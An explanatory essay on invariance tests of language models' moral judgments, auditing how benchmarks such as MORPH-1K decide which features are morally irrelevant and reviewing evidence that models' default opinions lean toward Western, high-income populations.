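# Demographic and cultural skew in language-model judgments of moral relevance

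## Invariance tests and the judgment that a feature does not matter

An invariance test changes a feature of a case that should make no difference to an AI system's judgment, and counts any change in the answer as a failure. Researchers now run these tests on the moral judgments of language models, which advise people on personal dilemmas and help moderate online posts. Each test depends on an earlier decision about which features should make no difference, and language models increasingly make that decision too. Their moral judgments are systematically closer to those of some populations than to those of others, and this skew can cause a test to record a reasonable answer as a failure.

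The term "invariance test" comes from software testing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented a checklist method for language software in which the tester makes "label-preserving" changes to a text, meaning changes that don't alter the right answer, and expects the output to stay the same. They tried it on commercial programs that classify text by tone. Swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline shouldn't affect its tone, yet Google's program changed its output in 20.8% of such swaps. They paired the invariance test with a directional test, in which the tester expects the output to change in a certain way. For example, the program shouldn't rate a tweet as more positive after someone adds "You are lame" to the end. Neither test requires anyone to have labelled the tweets beforehand.

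Invariance tests are attractive in ethics, where no agreed answer key exists, because they can reveal errors without one. Let f(x) be a model's answer to a case x, and let x′ be the same case with one feature changed. Suppose the right answer, whatever it is, is the same for x and x′. Then if f(x) and f(x′) differ, at least one of them is wrong, even if the tester can't tell which. The tester has to claim only that the two cases are morally alike, which is a much weaker claim than saying whether the act was wrong.

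*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) was an early application of invariance tests to law. To find errors in systems whose answers nobody can grade, it proposed rules of the form "if the inputs stand in relation P, the right answers must stand in relation Q", of which invariance is a simple instance. Fluri and colleagues took 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, had GPT-3.5-turbo reword one fact in each, checked by hand that the meaning had survived, and gave both versions to a program trained to predict rights violations. Rewording a random fact changed the program's decision only in close cases. When they reworded the fact the program weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" decisions flipped, against 7% of its "violation" decisions. A companion test checked whether a worse criminal record ever helped a suspect get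 bail. They made the records of 1,560 suspects better or worse, and in 78 cases GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

Later tests on moral cases gave mixed results. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that emotionally charged pictures and stories with no bearing on the case shifted models' judgments by 30% or more in some conditions, including on clear-cut cases. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Sachdeva (2026) found that surface changes flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the 4–13% range for the same models when an unchanged case was simply repeated. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Sachdeva treats the retelling as leaving the content unchanged, but a reader who thinks people's accounts of their own conduct deserve extra suspicion could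 regard some of those flips as good judgment.

Passing an invariance test is harder to interpret than failing one, because a model that called every act wrong would always pass. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) gives a less artificial example, using a published scenario about insider trading. The rate at which DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules varied by 70.7 percentage points across nine kinds of morally irrelevant rewording. Other models refused to trade whatever the wording, which could mean that they reliably reject insider trading or that they had learned to recognise this particular scenario in training. For the same reason, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) separates measures of consistency, such as whether a verdict stays the same when the order of presentation is reversed, from measures of validity, such as whether it agrees with the accepted moral of a fable.

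To claim that two cases are morally alike is also to judge that their differences don't matter. Aristotle's maxim was to treat like cases alike, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001), the maxim is empty until someone specifies which features make cases alike. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, Schauer makes this point against lawyers who talk as if they had simply found the likeness in the facts. Any two cases share some properties and differ in others, so a court that follows a precedent is deciding which differences to ignore. A tester who writes x and x′ makes the same decision. If that decision is wrong, the test's logic still holds, but the test wrongly faults models for treating the two cases differently.

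### Verdicts, relevance labels and weights

Three kinds of judgment are easy to confuse. A *verdict* answers the moral question about a case, such as whether an act was wrong. A *relevance label* is a judgment of whether a given feature of the case affects what the right verdict is. A *weight* is a judgment of how much that feature matters to the right verdict.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked people and six language models to list the morally relevant features of a short case, divide 100 points among those features, and reach an overall judgment. Then 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs. They rated Llama 3.3 no better than the human respondents at spotting features or weighting them, but better at drawing a clear conclusion. A clear conclusion is therefore weak evidence that a model has picked out the right features.

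Converting weights into relevance labels requires a cut-off. The scale in *BayesBench* (2026) has no zero and runs from 5, for an aspect that could reverse the verdict by itself, down to 1, for an incidental detail that "carries minimal moral weight". A feature at step 2 (useful background that would not shift the verdict alone) could be labelled relevant or irrelevant, depending on the cut-off the tester chose.

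Relevance also differs from influence. Psychologists have found that the smell of cinnamon rolls can alter people's moral judgments, but hardly anyone would defend a verdict by citing the smell. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists closeness of relationship among the things that shift people's views of what is permissible. This shows that closeness influences judgment, whereas a relevance label records whether people would stand by the shift and say that a cousin really does have a stronger claim than a stranger.

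### A dispute over a mother's care

An invented case illustrates the distinctions. A widow can no longer live alone, and her three grown children disagree about who should take her in. One of them, Robin, has a spare room but refuses, having already promised it for the year to someone who lost a home and asked for help. Was Robin wrong to refuse?

We now change one feature at a time and show the pairs to two hypothetical populations, A and B, neither of which represents a real country.

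| Feature | Original case | Changed case | A's label | B's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | It rains on the day the family meets | The day is dry | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Birth order | Robin is the eldest child | Robin is the middle child | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Kinship | Robin promised the room to a cousin | Robin promised it to a stranger | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Clothing | Robin wore black to the father's funeral | Robin wore a yellow coat | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

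People in A hold that any child with a spare room has a duty to give it to a parent in need, so they judge Robin wrong in every version. People in B hold that the duty falls on the eldest child, and that a promise to a cousin slightly excuses a refusal but a promise to a stranger does not.

In the kinship pair with Robin as the eldest, populations A and B both answer "wrong" to both versions, but they disagree about whether kinship is relevant. A considers it irrelevant, while B thinks the cousin's claim is real but too weak to outweigh an eldest child's duty. A tester who collected only verdicts would miss this disagreement. Populations can also agree about relevance and still give different verdicts. If Robin is the middle child and the weather varies, both call the weather irrelevant, but A answers "wrong" in both rain and sunshine, and B answers "not wrong" in both.

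Birth order and kinship are contested features, meaning that some populations count them as morally relevant and others do not. If the tester uses A's labels, a model that condemns the eldest child and excuses the middle one fails the test on the birth-order pair. B would judge that answer correct and would count condemning both children as a mistake.

Disagreements like this do occur. Ezulike, Lu and Chiu (2024), in *Aging and Caring*, interviewed 30 older people in Owerri, in southeast Nigeria, who were caring for other older people. Some said they had become carers because of their place in the family. Depending on the village, the duty to look after parents fell to the first son, the first daughter, the last son or the last daughter. Ezulike and colleagues contrast this with studies from Western countries, where carers cite personal responsibility and birth order seems to play no such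 role. The sample was small and grew by personal referral, so it can show that the norm exists but not how widely people hold it. People within a population can also disagree. One theme among the Chinese students in *Cross-cultural metathemes of Chinese and Japanese university students' perspective on parental care* was that the "firstborn concept" is an old belief that should be abandoned, which suggests that some people still hold it.

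On kinship, Esiaka, Adams and Osei-tutu (2020), in *Dilemma Tales as African Knowledge Practice*, asked 421 Ghanaian, African American and European American respondents how a professional should split limited money between retired parents, a spouse and a child. Ghanaians favoured parents over the spouse more than European Americans did. African Americans resembled the Ghanaians on that question but were closer to the European Americans on whether a frail parent should move to a care home. So a population's stance on one feature does not reliably predict its stance on another. The money task is also closer to a measure of weight than of relevance, since a respondent may think all three claimants matter and still rank them.

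The clearest evidence about moral relevance concerns honest mistakes. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) reviews a study of ten societies in which respondents judged, among others, a man who put poison in a local water source. In some versions he knew the substance was poison, and in others he believed it was safe. People in Los Angeles and similar places treated a justified mistake as a nearly complete excuse. Most of the other societies did not, and in some, people judged the mistaken man about as harshly as the deliberate one. Psychologists call the first group WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. The label spread through *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), a review criticizing behavioural scientists for generalizing about all of humanity from samples drawn entirely from such societies.

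Barrett and Saxe warn against reading the result as a ranking of cultures by how much they care about intentions. In Madagascar, people who consider intention irrelevant to incest still distinguish carefully between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and on purpose. A relevance label must therefore specify the feature, the type of case and the population judging it. "Intention matters in culture X" is too coarse because it omits the type of case.

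### Who supplies the labels

Test designers often rely on their own sense of what matters to decide which features are irrelevant. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues give the example of an injured person in the street, whose injury matters while the day of the week, the light and the person's clothing do not. Few would object to that judgment, but clothing at a funeral is a harder case. Populations A and B are both stipulated to consider a yellow coat irrelevant there, but it is easy to imagine a third population that would see it as an insult to the dead. Test designers can also consult experts such as moral philosophers, who are practised at drawing these distinctions but are not necessarily representative of any population.

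Another option is to ask the test's target population, the people whose judgments it is meant to represent. Existing surveys help only indirectly. Many studies of language models use the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey of values, as their human baseline. It has reached more than 450,000 respondents in 120 countries since 1981, according to the Policy Institute at King's in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, and its eighth wave began in 2024. But it covers opinions on topics such as trust, immigration and gender equality, which don't directly show whether people think birth order bears on Robin's refusal. Moral psychology is also limited as a source, because much of the earlier research used dilemmas about strangers, and *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments* points out that people expect different things of family.

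Researchers also use moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity). B's concern for kin would fit best under loyalty, and its concern for birth order perhaps under authority. The theory describes kinds of concern, so it cannot be used to determine which features of a particular case trigger them, and psychologists dispute whether its categories are the right ones.

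The remaining source of judgments that a feature does not matter is a language model. An annotator model labels features as relevant or irrelevant, or it writes or checks the changes that the test treats as irrelevant. The tested model is the one whose verdicts are being examined. The reasons for using an annotator model are largely practical. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, which introduces the 1,000-case invariance test MORPH-1K, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) describe human ratings as expensive, slow and hard to reproduce at the scale that new models demand. They add that strong models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time on some general-purpose tasks. That figure is encouraging for summaries and chat replies, but it is little evidence that a model can judge whether a feature such as birth order is morally relevant. It also leaves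 a circularity that they acknowledge for models that grade other models, since trusting the grader's sense of moral relevance requires already knowing that it has the ability under test.

Returning to human respondents does not fully solve the problem. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses on online survey platforms are compromised. In one study, up to 45% of submissions contained answers that had passed through a language model. A tester who pays a panel for human relevance labels may instead be getting labels from an unknown model.

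## Finding where a model's relevance judgments enter a test

Most invariance tests leave their relevance labels implicit in the materials. Usually someone asks a model for an irrelevant change, the model writes one, and the test treats it as irrelevant from then on. The first step in auditing a test is therefore to find every point in its construction where a person, program or model classified a feature as irrelevant.

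Relevance judgments can enter a test at six points. The writer of the cases chooses the facts in each story, which limits the kinds of moral concern the test can cover. The writer of the changes chooses what to add, remove or reword. An automatic filter may reject some of those changes, and people may check a sample of the rest. A model then lists features as relevant or gives a verdict for each version of a case. A person, another model or a formula determines whether the answers to the two versions count as the same.

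Most of the decisions an auditor finds this way are plainly harmless, and the purpose of the audit is to find the exceptions. For example, probably no population thinks a ticking clock affects who should care for an ageing parent.

### The six decisions in MORPH-1K

MORPH-1K suits a detailed audit because language models built most of it and Kilov, Guyot and colleagues published the prompts. In the test, a model reads a short moral case and lists the morally relevant features, then repeats the task with something irrelevant added to the case. A morally sensitive model should give much the same list both times.

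The cases began with the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD), which scores 3,270 words by how strongly people associate them with each of the five moral foundations and by how positive or negative they are. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues gave it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and asked for themes that exemplified each foundation. Claude produced 52 themes, which determined the moral concerns the cases would centre on. Surprisingly, it put environmental stewardship (based on words such as "planet" and "solar") and the safeguarding of constitutional freedoms under sanctity. None of its 20 themes for loyalty, authority and their opposites mentions family, parents or elders. People who think loyalty is owed first to kin would probably have produced a different list. Claude's notes describe the grouping of words as "manual", although Claude did the grouping, which is a reason not to rely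 on a model's account of its own method to establish who did what.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then wrote 4,532 cases from these themes, set among friends and family, at work, in institutions and in dealings with outsiders. Its prompt asked for character names from various cultural backgrounds, which diversifies the names but not necessarily the norms the characters live by. A program using the dictionary rejected 318 cases that had too few moral words or too weak a link to the intended foundation. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues selected 1,000 of the remaining cases, favoring those with the highest dictionary scores.

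There are three kinds of changes. The first puts an unrelated emotional story before the case, and the second puts an unrelated chat between a user and a chatbot there. The third adds details to the case itself. GPT-5.4 wrote these too, in two passes. It first added non-moral details, then features that "might be morally relevant under other circumstances", on the assumption that a competent reader would see that they don't matter in this case. The second pass makes the test harder, but it is also the most likely to introduce a contested feature, because deciding that a feature doesn't matter in this case takes a moral judgment.

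In the published example, the Patel family meets every New Year to divide up the care of its ageing relatives. Anika wants to pay an agency instead, while her father insists that the tradition teaches younger members their duties. GPT-5.4 added a ticking clock, creaking chairs and a spoon tapping a glass, none of which bears on the dispute. It also made Anika a nurse and had her mother sigh softly. Many people would say that a nurse has a stronger duty to help care for her relatives than someone without that training, while others might say that she already does her share of caring at work. The sigh seems to have come from a request for background sounds, but during an argument about family duty it is also evidence of how her mother feels about the proposal. A model that listed either detail as morally relevant would not obviously be wrong.

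The automatic filter could not have caught this. It accepted a modified case only if the ratio of moral to non-moral words was lower than in the original. Suppose a case has 40 moral words and 40 others, and a model adds 30 words, five of them moral. The ratio drops from 1 to 45/65, or about 0.69, so the case passes even though it has more moral words than before. More importantly, the dictionary scores each word separately, but "nurse" matters here because of its connection to the rest of the story. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues call the dictionary's scores crowd-sourced but don't say who the annotators were. An auditor should check the dictionary's documentation, since those annotators' judgments of which words are moral determined what the filter let through.

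Two human experts then independently reviewed the added details, stopping at 30 of the 1,000 cases after agreeing almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. Even if they had found no problems in a random sample of that size, the true rate of problem cases could still be nearly 10% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A larger sample would narrow that range, but it would not help identify contested features if both experts belonged to a population that considers those features irrelevant. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues don't describe the experts' backgrounds.

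Eight models then listed relevant features. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had helped to build the test and could share its skew. GPT-5.4 came sixth, so its score doesn't suggest that it gained from being tested on its own details.

The judge was a formula that relies on another model. Qwen3 Embedding 8B turns a text into a list of 4,096 numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts, sim(a, b), is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. If A is the set of features a model named for the original case and B the set it named for the changed one, the score from A to B is

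s(A→B) = (1/|A|) × Σ max sim(a, b),

where the sum runs over the features a in A, and the maximum picks out the closest match b in B. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues also calculated the score from B to A. To find out what a bad score looks like, they compared each model's answers to 500 pairs of unrelated cases and used the average as that model's floor.

| Tested model | Mean similarity | Floor | Gap |
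|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.855 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.853 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.853 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.850 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.849 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.834 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.824 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.803 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

Every model scored above its floor under every kind of change. But this shows only that a model's two answers about the Patels resemble each other more than they resemble its answer about an unrelated story. A more demanding benchmark would be the similarity between two answers to the same unchanged case, which Kilov, Guyot and colleagues don't report. Without it, a score of 0.85 could mean that the additions had no effect or a modest one.

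The formula is also insensitive to disagreement over a single feature, which is the kind that matters most here. Suppose a model lists ten features for the original Patel case, and the same ten plus "Anika is a nurse" for the changed one. If the ten match at 0.87 and the nurse feature's closest match is 0.65, the average from the changed case to the original is 0.85. The extra feature makes no difference in the other direction, so the model passes easily. MORPH-1K would therefore seldom penalize a model for treating a contested feature as relevant, or even for treating the clock as relevant. The formula can register gross failures, though. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues tested a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, and its scores fell to the floor or below it in several conditions.

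The number of features is more revealing, and it changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and condition. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues think the models mostly divided the same content differently, but they concede that some of the changes could be moral shifts that the similarity score is too coarse to detect. Some models may also have reasonably counted an added detail as relevant. The published tests give only significance levels, not whether the number rose or fell, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

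Kilov, Guyot and colleagues say that their results may generalize less widely because the cases are all in English and the taxonomy of moral concerns is Western. For an auditor, the taxonomy also matters within the test itself, because it shaped both the themes and the filter. The researchers describe the taxonomy as a sampling scaffold that a tester could replace with a better one.

### Does invariance avoid the need for a judge?

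Kilov, Guyot and colleagues propose invariance as an alternative to both human ratings, which are expensive and of doubtful authenticity, and model judges, which make the evaluation circular. They call this circularity a bootstrapping problem and compare it to having students mark each other's homework.

Their alternative is to add noise that doesn't change the moral structure of a case and check whether the model still lists the same features. They take earlier comparisons with people to show that models identify the right features in clean cases, so if the list stays the same, they conclude that the model is still identifying the right ones. Checking whether two lists match doesn't require anyone to judge whether either list is good.

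The last step is correct and is a real advantage, but the earlier steps have problems. The claim about clean cases relies on human baselines from studies that used other cases and mostly older models. If the people in those studies were a skewed sample, "the right features" means the features those people thought right. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues also recommend occasional checks of answer quality on the same cases, which would again require a human or model judge.

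The bootstrapping problem returns with the claim that the noise leaves the moral structure unchanged. GPT-5.4 classified Anika's being a nurse as irrelevant to the care of her relatives. A tester who relies on that classification has to assume that GPT-5.4 can distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones, but GPT-5.4 is one of the models being tested for that ability.

A defender of the method could reply that writing an irrelevant detail is much easier than finding the relevant ones in a cluttered story. This seems right for details like clocks and chairs, since even a model with little moral sensitivity could add a ticking clock without changing what is morally relevant. The reply is weaker for the second pass, in which the model had to pick features that often do matter and judge that they don't matter in this story.

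Invariance therefore moves the moral judgment from the grading of answers to the design of the test. This is an improvement because a model judge makes a new judgment about every answer, whereas a designer makes one judgment about each change, before seeing any answers, and the result is a sentence or two that anyone can read. Asking someone from the target population whether a particular sentence matters is far easier than asking them to grade a thousand lists of features. But if checking is that easy, it is unclear why it stopped at 30 cases.

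### Four other tests

*Discerning What Matters*, the earlier study by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, belongs in the audit because it depends as heavily on judgments of irrelevance as an invariance test does, and because MORPH-1K adopted its method of adding details. It has no pairs of cases, so it is not strictly an invariance test. For its second experiment, GPT-4o edited 30 narratives, and one independent moral philosopher chose the best 12. The finished cases mix relevant and irrelevant features, with no key showing which are which. Instead, 586 assessors compared pairs of answers and judged which had better identified the morally salient features. Of the assessors, 73% lived in the United Kingdom, and 90% were either Christian or had no religion.

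The study's best-known result is that four of the six models beat lay respondents at identifying features in the first experiment, which used published cases, but none did in the second, and three did worse than the lay respondents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated win rate against the lay answers, based on the fitted statistical model, fell from about 53% to about 41%. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues attribute the drop to the irrelevant details and to the novelty of the cases, which the models could not have seen in training. Both causes are plausible, but the assessors also changed between experiments. In the first, 69% of them lived in the United States or Canada. The design can't show how much of the drop, if any, came from using a different public with different views about what matters.

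The second experiment also included answers by nine professional philosophers living in the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore and one unnamed country. Assessors rated the philosophers' answers no better than the lay answers on any question. The sample is small, but the result does not support the idea that an expert check will match what a wider public considers relevant.

Most of the clutter in these cases is innocuous, such as a grandmother's blue hair or the sound of a train, but a few details are open to dispute. Chloe, who must decide whether to reveal a friend's infidelity, "follows the teachings of her local church". Anyone who thinks religious commitments create duties could say this affects what she ought to do. Other cases mention that a man is gay when he has to decide about life support or a stolen packet of gum. Some populations would treat that as morally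 significant, though a tester could have good reasons not to label it that way.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write changes to dilemmas from Reddit. In one prompt, van Nuenen and Sachdeva instructed it to alter "exactly ONE morally irrelevant detail", such as weather, time of day or a minor hobby, and to leave alone anything that could affect moral judgment. Gemini had to judge which details could do so. Unlike MORPH-1K, the study excluded its annotator model from the models it tested.

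Two reviewers audited 100 of the nearly 30,000 changed dilemmas and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. They agreed much less about whether Gemini had made unintended changes. One reviewer flagged 19 dilemmas and the other flagged eight. They gave the same answer for 75, which means that they both flagged only one dilemma (19 + 8 − 2 × 1 = 25 disagreements). Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the disagreements as minor matters of tone, awkward placement or details that didn't fit. Even so, two careful readers can evidently disagree about whether a dilemma contains unintended changes, and a summary figure for dilemmas that "passed" will hide that disagreement.

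Examples of the changes support this. A sentence about unusually warm weather is harmless. But in a dispute about body image, Gemini removed a sentence giving the narrator's age, sex, height and weight, and at least three of the four tested models changed their verdict. Many people would say those facts matter there. The retellings from another point of view, which flipped 24.3% of verdicts, are even more open to dispute. In one third-person version, "he" became "their partner", so the story no longer specified the man's sex. A population that assigns different duties to men and women would consider his sex relevant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such retellings can change how responsible or socially close the people seem, which can be morally relevant.

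The 7.5% flip rate for surface changes may also reflect more than noise. The noise figure counts a dilemma as unstable if any of three repeated runs disagreed, but the flip rate compares a single run with the usual verdict, so the noise figure overstates how often a single repeated run would disagree. Even without adjusting for this, GPT-4.1 flipped on 7.3% of surface changes, compared with a noise figure of 3.9%. An auditor with limited time could start by reading the changes behind those extra flips.

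People made the relevance decisions in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*. The emotional stories came from an existing database of human-written texts. The researchers removed by hand any that carried a moral lesson or described something extreme, such as a death in the family, since such an event could excuse someone from their usual duties. They then placed each story before a dilemma, joined by the word "Later". They did the checking themselves, and write that moral irrelevance "is highly subjective and contextual" and that they can't fully validate it.

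A few combinations of story and dilemma could be contested, but they can't explain most of the effect. In one pleasant story the reader drinks sparkling wine at a picnic, which might matter to people who consider drinking wrong, or to anyone if the next dilemma involves driving. In an unpleasant one a dirty, drunken stranger grabs the reader's sleeve, and for some people contact with filth might matter before a religious duty. In clear-cut cases, Llama 3.2 3B chose the moral action 96% of the time with no story, 75% after neutral stories and 66% after unpleasant ones. One of the neutral stories is about brushing out a hairdo after a party, which nobody would think bears on the dilemma. The drop after neutral stories is therefore good evidence of a fault in the model, and only the further nine points could reflect a response to the unpleasant content. Other tests could easily add neutral stories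 as a control. MORPH-1K uses the same 30 stories, so it also depends on the researchers' decisions about them.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* makes the strongest claim to neutrality, that its measures need no moral standard or expert baseline. Its main experiment gave nine models three simulated jobs, with decisions such as whether to sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and worded each situation in five ways. At one level of stakes, rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action in question by 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the rate changed by more than 50 points in at least one case.

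The design holds "every morally relevant feature" constant across the five wordings, and deciding which features those are requires a moral standard, if a modest one. The paper doesn't report who wrote the paraphrases or whether anyone checked them. Rewording is usually harmless, but a full rewrite could, for instance, change how respectfully the agent addresses the elderly customer, which some populations consider morally relevant. In the paper's insider-trading experiment, changing one name or stock symbol had small effects, while rewording whole messages had much larger ones. This could be because models are sensitive to surface wording or because longer rewrites more often alter the content by accident. Sensitivity to wording seems the likelier explanation for most of a 99-point swing, but settling the question would require reading the paraphrases.

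### An audit table

An auditor can record the answers in a table like this one, filled in for MORPH-1K. "Not stated" means that the published materials don't answer the question, which is itself a finding.

| Point of decision | What to find out | Answer for MORPH-1K | Look more closely if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the cases | Who chose the stories and the moral concerns in them? | Claude Opus 4.6 made the themes; GPT-5.4 wrote the cases | The themes omit concerns that are central for the target population |
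| Writer of the changes | Who decided what to add, remove or reword, and on what instructions? | GPT-5.4 added the details; the stories and chats came from existing collections | The instructions ask for features that matter in other cases |
| Automatic filter | What does it measure, and whose judgments does it use? | Ratio of moral to non-moral words in the eMFD; annotators not stated | It scores words without regard to the case |
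| Human check | Who checked, how many changes, and what did they disagree about? | Two experts, 30 of 1,000 cases; backgrounds not stated | The checkers all come from one population |
| Model that lists features | Did it also write or check any of the materials? | Eight models, two of which had helped to build the test | The annotator model is also a tested model |
| Judge of the answers | What counts as the same answer, and how small a difference can the judge detect? | Similarity from an embedding model, with unrelated cases as the floor | One extra feature hardly moves the score |

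## Measuring whose opinions a model's default answers match

When an audit shows that a language model supplied a test's relevance labels, the tester needs to know whose judgments those labels resemble. Researchers have mostly studied this question for opinions. They ask a model survey questions without naming any country, group or persona, then compare its default answers with those of people whose nationality, age, income or politics the survey recorded. The same method works for relevance labels once some people have supplied labels to compare with the model's.

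### How an opinion-alignment score works

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a benchmark of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans. For a question with four options from "a great deal" to "not at all", Pew's data show what share of each group, such as Democrats or people over 65, chose each option.

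The tester then needs the model's distribution over the same options. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so Santurkar and colleagues gave it the question with lettered options and recorded the probability of each letter. They left out the refusal option and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If a developer doesn't reveal these probabilities, the tester can ask the question many times and count the answers.

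To compare the two distributions, they used the Wasserstein distance W, which is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other. Moving all of the probability by one option counts as one unit of work. For a set Q of questions, the score is

score = (1/|Q|) × Σ [1 − W(model, group) / (N − 1)],

where N is the number of options for each question. W reaches its maximum, N − 1, when the model puts everything on the first option and the group puts everything on the last. The score therefore runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is a perfect match.

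Suppose the model's distribution is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0), group X's is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and group Y's is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). When the options are ordered, W is the sum of the gaps between two distributions' running totals.

| | Total after option 1 | After option 2 | After option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Group X | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Group Y | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For group X the gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so W is 0.6 and the score is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.80. For group Y the gaps are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so W is 1.6 and the score is about 0.47. The tester repeats this for every question and averages the scores.

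Other benchmarks use other distances. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which scores similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. This distance compares each distribution with the average of the two. If M is the average of P and Q, then

JS(P, Q) = √(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)),

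where each sum runs over the options. In the example above, the similarity is 0.68 for group X and 0.35 for group Y, so both methods rank X closer. But nothing in the Jensen–Shannon formula depends on which options are neighbours. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal", while one model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". On the OpinionQA score the models get 0.67 and 0. On the Jensen–Shannon measure both get 0, although the first model is obviously closer to the group.

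A measure can sensibly ignore the order of the options when they have no natural order, as when a survey asks whether an act is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Relevance labels usually have only two values, in which case the OpinionQA score is one minus the difference between the population's and the model's shares for either label. If 70% of a population calls birth order relevant and an annotator model does so in 20% of runs, the score is 0.50. For weights on a five-step scale, a tester should use a measure that accounts for order. Because the two benchmarks treat order differently, their scores are not comparable.

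### Which populations come out closest

Santurkar and colleagues compared the opinions of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 groups of Americans. Every group was closer to the public as a whole than any model was, and most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats differ from Republicans on climate change. The table gives some of the scores for two OpenAI models, davinci and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained davinci only to predict internet text, but also trained text-davinci-003 on human feedback.

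| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Davinci's answers were closest to the opinions of moderates and people on low incomes, while text-davinci-003's were closest to those of liberals and people on high incomes. The later model's answers were further than davinci's from the opinions of every group, including liberals, though people often describe the change as a shift towards liberals. The difference was greatest for conservatives and people on low incomes.

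An overall score can also mislead about a particular topic. Even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion, so someone building a test about family duties would learn little from a model's average over questions about guns, privacy and science. All nine models matched some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. A case like Robin's, about who should house an ageing mother, directly concerns the first two groups.

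GlobalOpinionQA extended the comparison to other countries, with 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model and found its default answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. But a model can differ widely on a moral question even from a population that is among its closest overall. About 31% of Americans and a similar share of Russians said sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, while the model gave that answer only 0.8% of the time.

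*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT on 262 World Values Survey items with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT was asked each question 1,000 times, and its answers were averaged. They were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, while Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away. Across the 49 nations with suitable data, GPT's answers resembled a population's less as its cultural distance from the United States grew (r = −0.70).

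This is the most widely cited evidence that models are WEIRD, but the data don't show which of the WEIRD traits explain the resemblance. Resemblance correlated even more strongly with national income per person and with the UN's Human Development Index (r = 0.85 for each). Uruguay's place near the top also suggests that "Western" is too coarse a label.

Another of their experiments is closer to a test of relevance than most survey questions are. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category. People elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because one is used on the other. Both answers are reasonable, and the choice depends on which kind of connection a person thinks is important. Across 20 such sets, GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

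The model in that study is now several generations old. MacAndrew reports in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (2026) that Atari's team later repeated the survey with newer models and in Spanish, and that the results hardly changed.

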